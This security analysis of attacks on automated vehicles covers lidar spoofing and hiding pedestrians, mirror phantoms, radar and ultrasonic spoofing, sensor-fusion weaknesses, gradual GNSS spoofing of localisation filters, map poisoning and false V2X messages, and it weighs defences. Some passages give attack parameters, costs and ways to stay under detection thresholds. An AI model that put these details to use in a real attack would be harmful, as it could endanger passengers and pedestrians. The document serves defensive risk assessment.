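| 30–40 m | 1.8–2.4 s | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 1.2–1.8 s | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 0.6–1.2 s | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
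| 0–10 m | under 0.6 s | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon result is strong. The braking distance from 60 km/h is about 20 metres, not counting reaction time. If the vehicle detected the pedestrian at 20 metres and took half a second to react, it would travel 8 metres before braking and still be doing about 39 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. The attack was no less reliable at higher speeds, although there were only four runs at each speed.

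The AT128 result is weaker than the headline figure of 100% down to 40 metres suggests. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack. In the last 10 metres, it missed the pedestrian more often without the attack, which suggests that small differences in the AT128 results mean little. The attack clearly worked at longer distances, but a vehicle that detects a pedestrian at 40 metres has more than a second to react and can still stop.

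A person was driving in all of these runs. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small driverless vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. When they injected a ghost wall instead, the vehicle braked from 15 km/h to a stop and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

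This test is the better evidence of danger to a whole vehicle, but it used low speeds and an older lidar, a Velodyne VLP-32c. Its obstacle detection grouped neighbouring points and had no learned model. Sato and colleagues consider a crash at higher speed very likely to be feasible, which is a reasonable inference from the two tests together. They add that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

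The set-up cost roughly $14,000, mostly for general laboratory instruments, which fits the medium feasibility of the lidar follower in the earlier TARA example fairly well. But hiding a pedestrian has a severe impact, so its risk is 4, compared with 3 for the phantom car. An analyst should therefore give it a separate threat scenario.

### Which attacks newer lidars resist

Some newer lidars randomise when they fire, which stops an attacker from placing false points at a chosen distance because the attacker no longer knows when to send the pulse. This protects against synchronised phantoms and the removal method of Cao and colleagues. Sato and colleagues could inject more than 1,000 points into the lidar data of a car travelling at 60 km/h, but only on the older VLP-32c, which has a predictable scan pattern. Randomisation does not stop flooding, which needs no synchronisation.

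Pulse fingerprinting is aimed at foreign pulses in general. The lidar sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. A flood of pulses can still match by chance. In the simple model that Sato and colleagues use, the probability is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

where $T_\alpha$ is the error in the gap that the lidar tolerates, and $T_A$ is the time between attack pulses. For example, if the tolerance is a tenth of the time between attack pulses, one attempt in ten succeeds. Halving the tolerance halves the chance. The attacker can send pulses faster, but the laser then overheats and its pulses become too weak to override the real echo.

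Sato and colleagues avoided this by flooding the lidar only while it scanned the object they wanted to hide, which gave the laser time to cool. The table shows the share of points they removed within an angle of about 20 degrees in stationary tests.

| Lidar with fingerprinting | Continuous flooding | Flooding limited to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Hesai AT128 | at most about 20% | 100% |
| Hesai XT32 | at most about 20% | 96% |
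| Livox Mid-360 | practically all | not needed |

The driving tests suggest that the attack has to remove about 95% of an object's points to fool the detector completely, so a removal rate of 20% is probably not enough. Fingerprinting therefore defeated the simple attack on two of the three lidars. It failed on the Mid-360, probably because the tolerance was too wide. A purchasing department therefore can't tell whether a lidar resists the attack just by asking whether it has fingerprinting.

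Targeted flooding also has limits. Widening the attacked angle to 60 degrees reduced the share of points removed from the XT32 to 38%, although the share stayed at 90% for the AT128. Attackers also need to know roughly where the lidar is scanning, and in the driving test the attack receiver sometimes missed the lidar's signal.

Manufacturers added both features to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, and security is a side benefit. Eye safety limits how complex the fingerprints can be, because more pulses mean more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Sato and colleagues therefore also recommend that vehicles detect the random scatter a flood leaves in the point cloud and respond, for example by slowing down. The attack would then cause a delay instead of a possible collision, but driverless vans would be easier to obstruct deliberately.

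### Mirrors, shadows and radio interference

Randomisation and fingerprinting can't help if the false echo comes from the lidar's own pulse. A lidar calculates an object's position as if light had travelled in a straight line. If its pulse hits a mirror 10 metres ahead, bounces to a parked car 8 metres from the mirror and returns the same way, the lidar reports a car 18 metres ahead. A tilted mirror can also hide an obstacle by sending the pulses elsewhere. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes both uses, neither of which requires the attacker to have a laser or electronics.

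*MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence based on brightness. In its recordings, mirror phantoms were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as the background at the same range. An attacker who knows the defence can look for a brighter object to reflect, but a car that looks bright to a person may be dark to a lidar, which makes the search harder. The phantom of a white car was only 0.135 times as bright as the background.

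After the phantoms in the data were made roughly twice as bright, the test still confirmed the phantom in all 18 simulated drives, as early as before. Its recall, the share of what it should catch that it does, was 81.6% on average in simulation and 89.3% on the recordings. *MirrorGuard* also considers an attacker who puts a phantom next to a real object so that the defence deletes the real object's points too. Any filter that removes suspicious points needs to be checked against this attack, since it could otherwise hide a pedestrian.

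In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues exploited the gap, or shadow, that a solid object leaves in the point cloud behind it. An attacker who creates such a shadow can make the detector report an object. The paper reports a 100% success rate for its defence, BB-Validator, with detection accuracy remaining high. That figure applies only to shadow attacks, not to attacks that use lasers or mirrors.

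*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) showed that lidars can also be attacked without light, using electromagnetic interference that can affect the receiving circuit, the monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. The attacks worked even though lidars undergo strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. That testing mainly covers interference that occurs in normal use, whereas an attacker can choose the signal that does the most harm. Better shielding would counter such attacks more directly than fingerprinting.

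### How radar can report a false distance and speed

Most car radars send a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time the echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the radar calculates the distance from the difference $f$:

$$d = \frac{c \cdot f}{2S}$$

Here $S$ is how fast the frequency rises. When $S$ is 20 megahertz per microsecond, a car 30 metres ahead produces a difference of 4 megahertz. A false reflection with a difference of 2 megahertz makes the radar report an object at 15 metres.

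The radar measures speed by comparing successive echoes. If an object moves closer between two of them, the wave arrives at a slightly different point in its cycle. This phase shift $\Delta\varphi$ gives the relative speed

$$v = \frac{\lambda \cdot \Delta\varphi}{4\pi T}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $T$ is the time between echoes. At 77 gigahertz, the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres. With 50 microseconds between echoes, an object approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the phase by about 92 degrees. A device that adds this shift to its false reflection creates a phantom approaching at 36 km/h, even if the device itself is standing still.

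The tracker can check whether an object's measured distance and speed agree over time. A phantom that appears to approach at 10 metres per second has to come one metre closer every tenth of a second. If it doesn't, the tracker can discard it. This stops a crude attack, but an attacker who controls both values can make them consistent. The radar could also vary its signal unpredictably, for the same reason that lidars vary their timing.

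Researchers have both modelled radar and attacked real hardware. Sato and colleagues cite a low-cost 2019 distance-spoofing attack on this type of radar by Miura, Machida and colleagues, and 2016 contactless attacks on vehicle sensors by Yan, Xu and Liu. An attacker can hide an object from radar without a transmitter, by placing a smooth metal surface in front of it to reflect the wave away and weaken the echo. The metal has to stay between the vehicle and the object, which is easier when the object is a parked car than when it is a person crossing the street.

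### Ultrasonic sensors

Ultrasonic sensors use the same formula as lidar, with the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second, in place of the speed of light. A wall one metre behind the van returns an echo after 5.8 milliseconds, and a false echo after 2.9 milliseconds makes the wall appear half a metre away. A timing error of one millisecond changes the measured distance by only 17 centimetres, compared with 150 kilometres for lidar. Timing is therefore not a great obstacle for an attacker, but getting close enough is, because these sensors only cover the two metres nearest the vehicle.

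A false ultrasonic echo can stop a vehicle from parking or moving off. Noise at the right frequency can drown out real echoes, and soft material can absorb the sound so that no echo returns. Yan, Xu and Liu studied ultrasonic sensors too. The usual damage scenario is a dent or a blocked vehicle, but an analyst should not rate every case as negligible. A driverless van reversing out of a yard may rely on these sensors to detect a small child who is too close for its other sensors. A varying pulse pattern would make false echoes harder to produce, and a rear-facing camera would provide a second source of data.

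### What several sensors can and cannot correct

The common reply to all these attacks is that vehicles have several sensors, and an attacker would have to fool them all. Whether that is true depends on how sensor fusion resolves a disagreement. A simple method weights each measurement by how accurate the sensor usually is. For a lidar distance $d_L$ and a camera distance $d_C$ with typical errors $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_C$, the combined estimate is

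$$\hat d = \frac{d_L/\sigma_L^2 + d_C/\sigma_C^2}{1/\sigma_L^2 + 1/\sigma_C^2}$$

Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead and the camera estimates this correctly, with a typical error of 2 metres. A spoofed lidar gives a distance of 30 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. Weighting each measurement by the inverse square of its typical error gives a combined estimate of 29.98 metres, so the correct camera measurement has almost no effect. This weighting is sensible in normal traffic, where the lidar is more accurate, but wrong under attack, because the typical error does not include errors an attacker introduces.

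The software could detect this, because the two measurements differ by five times the normally expected error. It should then treat them as conflicting instead of averaging them.

Learned fusion models can have the same bias. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shifted the timing of one data stream relative to the other. With delayed lidar data, the fusion model reported a pedestrian who was not in the current camera image. In another case, the lidar data contained no pedestrian, so the model missed one who was in the camera image. The timing of the streams depends on a shared clock, so the manufacturer has to list that clock as an asset. Zhang and colleagues similarly trace how removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision in systems where lidar dominates the fusion. To cause the collision, the attacker also has to keep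 the object hidden for a long time while the vehicle is already close to it.

Giving every sensor an equal vote would not solve the problem. Suppose a van has $n = 3$ sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) and brakes if at least $k$ of them report an obstacle. An attacker has to fool $k$ sensors to add a phantom obstacle and $n-k+1$ to hide a real one, so raising $k$ makes phantoms harder to add but real obstacles easier to hide.

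| The van brakes if | Sensors to fool to add a phantom | Sensors to fool to hide an object |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor reports an obstacle | 1 | 3 |
| two of three agree | 2 | 2 |
| all three agree | 3 | 1 |

More protection against one attack therefore means less against the other. Real fusion software is more complicated than a vote, but it involves the same trade-off. A manufacturer might reasonably accept more phantom braking in a city, where missing a pedestrian is the worse outcome, and require more agreement between sensors on a motorway.

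Sensor redundancy stops many attacks. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that spoofing attacks that had worked against lidar alone could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion. For example, a phantom car spoofed into the lidar data fails because the camera shows an empty road.

Extra sensors help less if they don't cover the same area or don't measure the same thing. Vehicles with several lidars usually have only one scanning each area, because overlapping lidars interfere with each other. Sato and colleagues therefore doubt that an attacker would need to fool more than one. Pairing a radar with a camera does not make up for every camera fault either. *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* tested five algorithms with blurred images, including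 blur from a disturbed camera stabiliser. In these preliminary results, performance fell steadily as the disturbance increased.

### When camera and lidar agree on something false

Hallyburton and colleagues also found a way to get false lidar points past the camera check. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a box around a car in the image could correspond to a car at many distances. These possible positions form a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off. If an attacker puts false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, the points are consistent with the camera image, which shows a car in that direction.

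According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a frustum attack can shift a nearby car's apparent position by several metres by adding a few false lidar points in front of or behind it. Adaptive cruise control may then treat the car as speeding up or slowing down. All eight perception algorithms tested were vulnerable, including those that combine camera and lidar data. The attacker can also move the points gradually from frame to frame so that the tracker accepts the motion. However, the attack cannot make a car appear on an empty road, and radar measurements of the real car's distance and speed would conflict with the false position.

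Adding radar makes the attack harder, but *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* targets systems that combine cameras, lidar and radar. One object can affect several sensors at once, because its shape affects the laser reflections, its surface affects the camera image and its material affects the radar echo. This undermines safety arguments that multiply the success rates of attacks on individual sensors as if they were independent. If attacks on two sensors each work 10% of the time and are independent, both work together 1% of the time. If one object fools the second sensor in 80% of the cases in which it fools the first, both fail together 8% of the time.

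### Tape on the sensor

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented Perspective-Shift Attacks at VehicleSec, the vehicle security symposium of the computing association USENIX. Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026) explains that the attacker puts a special tape over the lidar or the camera. In November, ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026) reported that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can be enough to cause serious accidents, apparently referring to the same research at the Technical University of Munich.

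Judging by its name, the tape seems to make objects appear in a different direction. If it shifted them by a hypothetical three degrees, a car 40 metres ahead would appear about 2 metres to the side, perhaps in the next lane. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting would not help, because the echoes would be genuine.

Laskov gives no success rates, so an analyst has little basis for a precise rating. Like the dotted camera sticker, the tape affects one vehicle at a time. The attack needs physical contact, but a very low rating for that reason alone would be too optimistic, because the sensors are on the outside of the vehicle and a van may be parked on the street all night.

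Redundancy should work fairly well if only one sensor has tape on it. The directions measured by the lidar and the camera would then differ by a similar amount for every object, which the vehicle could detect within a short distance of setting off. Matching tape on both could remove that difference, but a radar behind the bumper would still measure the original directions, though rather coarsely. For a fleet of driverless vans, the cheapest countermeasure may be for somebody to wipe and inspect the sensors before the first trip of the day.

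## False positions and manipulated maps

A van that detects every car and pedestrian correctly can still leave the road if its estimate of its own position is wrong. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) reports that most highly automated driving systems use perception only to detect obstacles and rely on localisation alone to detect that the vehicle is leaving its lane. If the position estimate is off by a metre to one side, the van is centred in the lane on its map but a metre off-centre on the street. Moving the lane on the map by a metre would have the same result.

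### How a vehicle works out where it is

A GNSS receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive, converts those times to distances, and calculates its position from them. With corrections from ground stations, a good receiver is accurate to centimetres, but the atmosphere and reflections from buildings can make the error much larger.

Between satellite measurements, software estimates position by adding up the acceleration and rotation that the motion sensors record, so small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error $b$ causes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$ after $t$ seconds. If $b$ is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is half a metre off after 10 seconds and 18 metres off after a minute. Motion sensors can therefore keep track of position through a short tunnel but not a long one.

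The van can also match its lidar scan, or the lane lines in its camera image, against a detailed map. Lidar matching is very accurate in good conditions, but rain, fog or an outdated map makes it less reliable.

A filter combines these sources. Shen and colleagues found a Kalman filter in 14 of the 18 recent papers on vehicle and robot localisation that they surveyed. Reduced to one dimension, its update is

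$$\hat{x} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $x$ is the position predicted from the motion sensors, $z$ is a new measurement from the satellites or the map matching, and $\hat{x}$ is the corrected estimate. $P$ and $R$ are the squares of the typical errors of the prediction and the measurement. As in the earlier camera and lidar example, the more precise source counts for more.

Most such filters also have an outlier test, which typically discards a measurement if

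$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841$$

Normal errors exceed this limit about once in 20 measurements.

### Why a slow drift passes the test

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are weak at street level. Jamming drowns them out with noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and reports no fault. Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce. Nie ufajcie nawigacji* (2026), a Polish press report on a study of GPS interference, also describes meaconing, in which the attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay.

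Suppose the typical error is 0.1 metres for the van's predicted position and 0.2 metres for its satellite position. Then $K$ is 0.2, and the test rejects any satellite position more than about 0.44 metres from the prediction. A false signal that suddenly puts the van one metre to the right scores 20 and fails.

Suppose the false position moves to the right by only 5 centimetres per second. Each second, lidar matching first pulls the estimate back towards the true position, and then the satellite measurement pulls it to the right. In the table, high-confidence lidar matching removes half the accumulated error each time, while low-confidence matching removes only 5%. For simplicity, $K$ and the rejection limit stay constant.

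| Time | Error in satellite position | Error in estimate, lidar matching confident | Error in estimate, lidar matching unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.25 m | 0.07 m | 0.11 m |
| 10 s | 0.50 m | 0.16 m | 0.29 m |
| 15 s | 0.75 m | 0.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 20 s | 1.00 m | 0.00 m | 0.70 m |

When the matching reports low uncertainty, the filter rejects the satellite position from the 11th second onwards, because the estimate has stayed near the true position while the false one has moved away. When the matching reports high uncertainty, the estimate follows the false position so closely that the filter accepts every measurement. The van then steers 70 centimetres to the left to correct a 70-centimetre error to the right that does not exist.

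### The *Drift with Devil* experiments

Shen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could cause such a drift in the localisation filter of Baidu's Apollo software. The filter is normally accurate to about 5 centimetres. They calculated that a vehicle has to be 0.9 metres off to leave a local road and 2.4 metres off to enter the oncoming lane. On a motorway, the distances are 1.9 and 2.9 metres.

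Shen and colleagues first searched for the largest error an attacker could cause in 10 seconds. In artificial data without sensor noise, it was less than 8 centimetres. In a recording of a real drive, it was less than 0.9 metres in 76% of the 10-second periods, but more than 2 metres in 14%. In that 14%, the error grew exponentially until the filter treated the correct lidar positions as outliers and discarded them, which they call the take-over effect. It occurred mainly when the filter's estimate and the lidar matching were both uncertain, because the filter then relied more on the satellite positions.

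An attacker cannot observe the filter's internal state, but can follow the vehicle and watch how it reacts to a small false offset. If the vehicle drifts visibly within its lane, the filter's position estimate is probably uncertain, and the attacker increases the offset quickly. This attack, called FusionRipper, was tested on six recorded drives, with up to two minutes per attempt.

| Attack on the Apollo filter | Vehicle leaves the road | Vehicle enters the oncoming lane |
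|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest rate of the six | 97% | 91.3% |
| Settings learned on other drives, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random false positions, one recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The second row is the better basis for a feasibility rating, because the attacker in the first row already knows which settings work best on that stretch of road. An attacker can learn the settings in at most half a day of trial attacks on the same vehicle model, for example by ordering rides in a driverless taxi.

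Five of the six recordings came without a detailed map, so the researchers assumed perfect lidar positions for them, which should have made the attack harder. But nobody spoofed a real vehicle in these tests, and the success rates refer to the filter's output. In a separate simulation with the complete Apollo software, the vehicle hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one available to the researchers, so they could not tell whether other companies' vehicles were vulnerable.

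The spoofing equipment can be cheap. Shen and colleagues cite a simple device that costs $223. Following the van closely and measuring its position to within a few centimetres is harder, and probably takes a second vehicle with similar sensors. On the points scale from the TARA example, this attack might score 18, the same as the lidar phantom, which means medium feasibility. A van that leaves the road can kill people, so the impact is severe and the risk is 4.

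The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, discusses GNSS spoofing under sensing systems, whose risks the experts generally scored lower. It lists localisation and mapping under processing and decision-making systems, which it identifies as particularly critical. An analyst who rates only the receiver could underestimate the attack, because the severe damage occurs when the filter passes the false position to the planner.

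### Comparing the signal with the vehicle's own movement

Newer detection methods look at how the disagreement develops over time. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance moved according to the satellites with the distance moved according to the vehicle's own sensors:

$$r_t = \Delta p_t^{\text{GNSS}} - \Delta p_t^{\text{vehicle}}$$

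A neural network then receives this difference, its change since the previous step, and the change in that change.

In the example above, the sideways difference is 5 centimetres per second. A single difference of that size could be noise, but random errors would largely cancel out over 20 seconds, while these add up to a metre. However, a heading error of only 0.2 degrees at 50 km/h would produce the same difference without an attack.

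On two of three sets of real driving data, the method had the best F1 scores of the models compared, 0.95 and 0.98. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacked moments the method catches, and 1 is perfect. In the set with the higher score, it detected both attacks within four measurements of their start. Two attacks are too few to tell how reliably it would catch others, especially from an attacker who knows the method and introduces the drift more slowly.

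*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) added simulated attacks to recorded drives and set its alarm threshold at the largest normal difference between GPS and the in-vehicle sensors. A threshold that high mainly prevents false alarms, although according to the paper it should reduce missed attacks. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the difference below the threshold.

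A careful spoofer can make a false route fit both the road network and the vehicle's actual movements. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions matches the camera images. This check could reveal a false turn at a junction, but a van drifting 90 centimetres sideways would probably still appear to be driving straight ahead.

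### Signatures on satellite messages

Since 24 July 2025, the EU's Galileo satellites have officially offered Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), a free service for checking that navigation messages are genuine. It adds a digital signature that a receiver can verify with a public key. Many receivers need only new software to use it. According to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, from the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), it also works in cities.

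The European Space Agency (ESA) took receivers to Jammertest, an annual outdoor test of jamming and spoofing in Norway. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers with OSNMA could distinguish genuine messages from altered ones. It gives no success rates and does not cover the steering of automated vehicles.

OSNMA authenticates the satellite's orbit and clock data, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. A delay of 10 nanoseconds adds 3 metres to the apparent distance. A meaconing attack rebroadcasts genuine messages with a delay, so their signatures can still be valid. Receivers need additional checks to look for suspicious delays.

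The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that OSNMA neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. A planned Signal Authentication Service will authenticate the ranging signal itself, and a future version of OSNMA will also cover GPS navigation data. Until then, an attacker can easily bypass the check if the receiver falls back on unsigned GPS messages whenever Galileo fails it.

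All trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a smart tachograph with OSNMA. A tachograph records driving and rest times, so the likely attacker is a driver or haulage company trying to hide a violation. The vehicle's driver assistance or automated driving system does not necessarily use the authenticated position too.

### Interference on real roads

GNSS interference has affected road transport, mostly by disrupting navigation and services that depend on position. On 17 December 2025, jamming in the Chinese city of Nanjing paralysed ride-hailing and food delivery apps, according to the South China Morning Post's *Targeted jamming incident blinds GPS and BeiDou in east China’s Nanjing* (2025). 陈 and 孟 (2026) report that later analysis traced the failure to local suppression of civilian satellite signals. Many people had first thought that the map was broken.

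In Poland, the interference has lasted much longer. Gov.pl's *When GPS lies* lists road transport among the first sectors affected and says truck drivers have reported tachograph problems. Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications measured errors in smartphones and civilian receivers on 63% of the first 19 days of August 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Дроны падают, корабли теряют ориентацию* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that also mentions effects on urban transport and scooter rental.

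Analysts should not rate road risks from the well-known GPS interference maps, because these use data from aircraft. According to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, red areas are those where more than 10% of passing aircraft detected interference within a day. Buildings and the curvature of the Earth shield a van from many distant transmitters whose signals can reach an aircraft, but the maps would miss a small portable jammer in a nearby car.

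None of these reports describes an automated vehicle that left its lane because of interference. That is weak evidence of safety, because few such vehicles drive in the affected areas and investigators might not recognise the cause. Many vehicles could receive a false position. In China alone, more than 100 million passenger cars use the BeiDou satellite system for navigation and positioning, according to an industry white paper cited in Xinhua's *China's satellite navigation industry reports growth in 2025* (2026).

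### How false data could get into a map

A detailed driving map contains landmarks that a vehicle matches against its lidar or camera data, the shape and direction of each lane, and rules such as speed limits. Survey vehicles record the first version. Customers' cars may then report changes, a server distributes the updates, and each vehicle stores a copy. False data could enter at any of these steps.

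| Step | False lane | False speed limit | False road closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Spoofed satellite signals shift the survey vehicle's position, and the lane with it | The survey software misreads a sign with a sticker on it | Someone sets up barriers on the day of the survey |
| Crowdsourced updates | Many cars in an area with spoofing report the same shift | False accounts report a new sign | False accounts report a blocked road |
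| Distribution | An intruder on the server moves a lane | An intruder raises the limit | An attacker resends an old map with a closure that has ended |
| Storage in the car | Someone with access to the computer edits the lane | The same person edits the limit | The same person marks the road as closed |

These are plausible attacks, inferred from how maps are made. The experiments by Shen and colleagues showed only the final effect, that a vehicle 90 centimetres out of place can leave the road. They did not test how easily someone could change a map.

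The survey step weakens a defence from the earlier TARA example, where a map entry protected the van from a printed pattern on a stop sign. If the map company reads signs with a similar model, the same pattern could fool both the survey vehicle and the van. The manufacturer should find out how the entry got into the map before counting it as a second source.

A map company could require several cars to agree before it accepts a crowdsourced update, but false accounts can outnumber genuine cars. If three genuine cars report a limit of 50 km/h and four false accounts report 80, the median report is 80. Requiring more reports helps little if the attacker can create more accounts, so the company has to verify that each report comes from a different real vehicle. This check does not help if a spoofed positioning signal has misled the genuine cars, but comparing the reported lane positions with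 fixed landmarks could reveal the shift.

Map updates may pass through cloud servers, and Yousseef and colleagues mention that Waymo stores and processes them there. A digital signature lets the car detect changes made after signing, both on the server and in transit. The signed file also needs a version number and an expiry date to stop an attacker from resending an old map. The car should check the signature each time it loads the map, because someone could alter the stored copy after the download. The signature does not help if the company itself signs a map with a false lane, just as it does not help if the company signs a backdoored model.

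Map security also matters for cars with a human driver. In *China tracks surge in geospatial information industry*, Seibo (2026) reports that driving maps in major Chinese cities already widely support automation below level 3 on ordinary roads. Six cities in a national pilot programme are testing how connected vehicles can use high-definition maps securely.

### When the map and the sensors disagree

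If the landmarks around the van no longer match the map, confidence in the lidar match drops and the filter relies more on the satellites. The take-over effect occurs under this condition, so an attacker could tamper with landmarks to set up a spoofing attack. It would be safer for the van to slow down when the match deteriorates without an obvious reason such as snow.

For a speed limit, the planner could use the lower of the map and camera values. If the map gives 80 km/h and the camera reads 50, the van drives at 50 and needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop instead of 35. But an attacker could then slow the van to 30 km/h on a motorway, with fast trucks behind it. The planner should therefore also check that the value is plausible for the type of road.

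A false closure on the map usually causes only a detour, although an attacker could use it to send a delivery van down a chosen street. A missing closure is more dangerous, because the van may detect a removed bridge or an open trench too late to stop. The van should therefore always obey temporary barriers, even when the map shows the road as open.

Shen and colleagues suggest camera-based lane detection as an independent check. In 2020, Apollo used it only to calibrate the camera, and Autoware did not use it at all, so neither could detect the conflict this way. The check would need to allow for planned lane changes and worn markings, and an attacker could also paint false lines.

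Detecting the conflict does not give the van a reliable position. If the van just stops, it may be in a motorway lane, and Shen and colleagues point out that it cannot safely find the hard shoulder without one. A better fallback would be to ignore the satellites, follow the lane markings by camera at reduced speed, and use the motion sensors to cover short gaps in the markings. A manufacturer that relies on this fallback has to test it with satellite positioning switched off, including at night and on roads with worn markings.

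## False radio messages and radio links as a way in

A connected van broadcasts its estimated position to nearby vehicles, so spoofing its satellite signals also gives those vehicles a wrong position. An attacker who controls a vehicle can also send false positions on purpose. In both cases, the content of the message misleads the receiving vehicle's driving software. An attacker can also use a programming error in a mobile, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection to break into the vehicle's computers. An analyst should treat false messages and break-ins as separate threat scenarios, because false messages can mislead a van whose software has no programming errors, and checking message content does not fix such errors.

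### What a V2X message contains and what its signature proves

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes three European message types. A cooperative awareness message (CAM) gives the sender's position, speed and heading. A decentralised environmental notification message (DENM) reports a hazard or an accident. A collective perception message (CPM) lists objects that the sender's sensors have detected, such as pedestrians.

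Ordinary cars already send CAMs and DENMs. *CAMASA* (Iandolo, Savarese and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40 million CAMs and 2 million DENMs recorded in Modena, Italy, mainly from production Volkswagens with factory-fitted V2X. On average, a car sent a CAM about every 0.4 seconds, which could also include the steering angle and whether the driver was braking. Almost all the DENMs reported growing traffic or a stationary vehicle.

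The car signs each message with a secret key and attaches a certificate from an authority confirming that the key belongs to an approved device. The receiver can then verify that an approved device signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. To protect the driver's privacy, the car uses pseudonyms that it changes regularly. However, Iandolo and colleagues developed a method for linking a car's messages across these changes during a trip.

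The signature does not prove that the content is true, a weakness already noted for Annex 5. The owner could tamper with the software that fills in the message, or with the sensors that supply its data, and the car would sign the result as usual.

### False hazards, false identities, replay and jamming

The simplest false message reports a hazard that does not exist. A parked car could send a DENM warning of a stationary vehicle around the next bend, and approaching vans would slow down unnecessarily. A message giving a false speed can be more dangerous, because it may cause a van to keep going when it should brake.

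A Sybil attack (one attacker posing as many vehicles) is easier if a car holds several pseudonym certificates that are valid at the same time, since it can then sign messages as several different cars. The certificate authority can limit how many are valid at once, but the car then has fewer pseudonyms to switch between and is easier to track.

In an early study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018, Chen and colleagues showed that false vehicle data could mislead a system that adjusts traffic lights to approaching traffic, causing congestion rather than a crash. The congestion also affects drivers whose cars have no V2X equipment.

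In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The signature is still valid, so the receiver has to check the time in the signed message. This check stops an outsider, but the owner of a genuine car could sign old data with a new time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) includes a related attack in which a car sends correct values after a deliberate delay. At 50 km/h, a one-second delay makes the car appear 14 metres behind its actual position.

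An attacker needs no certificate to jam the radio. A van that uses V2X only as an extra source falls back on its own sensors and loses warnings about what is around a bend. Jamming is more dangerous if the software treats a lack of messages as evidence that nobody is coming, so the manufacturer should test what the van does when the messages stop.

Gaber and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. In each attack run, 374 of them were attackers, and 150 of the others adjusted their speed to the messages they received. The last column counts collisions in which at least one vehicle was following a command based on an attacked message.

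| Attack | Collisions | Linked to an attacked message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| False position or missing messages | 74 | 1 |
| False speed and motion | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Replayed or outdated data | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding with messages | 65 | 0 |
| False emergency braking and attacks at junctions | 60 | 1 |

Only false speed messages made a clear difference to the number of collisions. Each attack ran once, in one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so a difference of ten collisions either way could be chance. For example, collisions fell under false emergency warnings, but chance is a more plausible explanation than the warnings preventing accidents.

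In one of the false-speed collisions, a stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h. The van behind it, which was almost at a standstill, accelerated to follow and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h. A real van would probably have braked, because its radar or camera would have detected the car in front. The simulation disabled the normal check for a safe following speed while V2X commands were active. It also disabled message signatures, although these would not have stopped an attacker with a valid certificate.

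The simulation also showed that the effects of a false message can spread through a true one. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so vehicle A started to move and accurately reported its own movement. Vehicle B received A's message and started to move too. Checking whether A's message was true would not have protected B, because the message was accurate.

Auto-ISAC's Automotive Threat Matrix is of limited help in planning tests for these attacks. Gaber and colleagues matched their 76 attack variants to it, and 71 fell under the same technique.

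### A plausibility check with numbers

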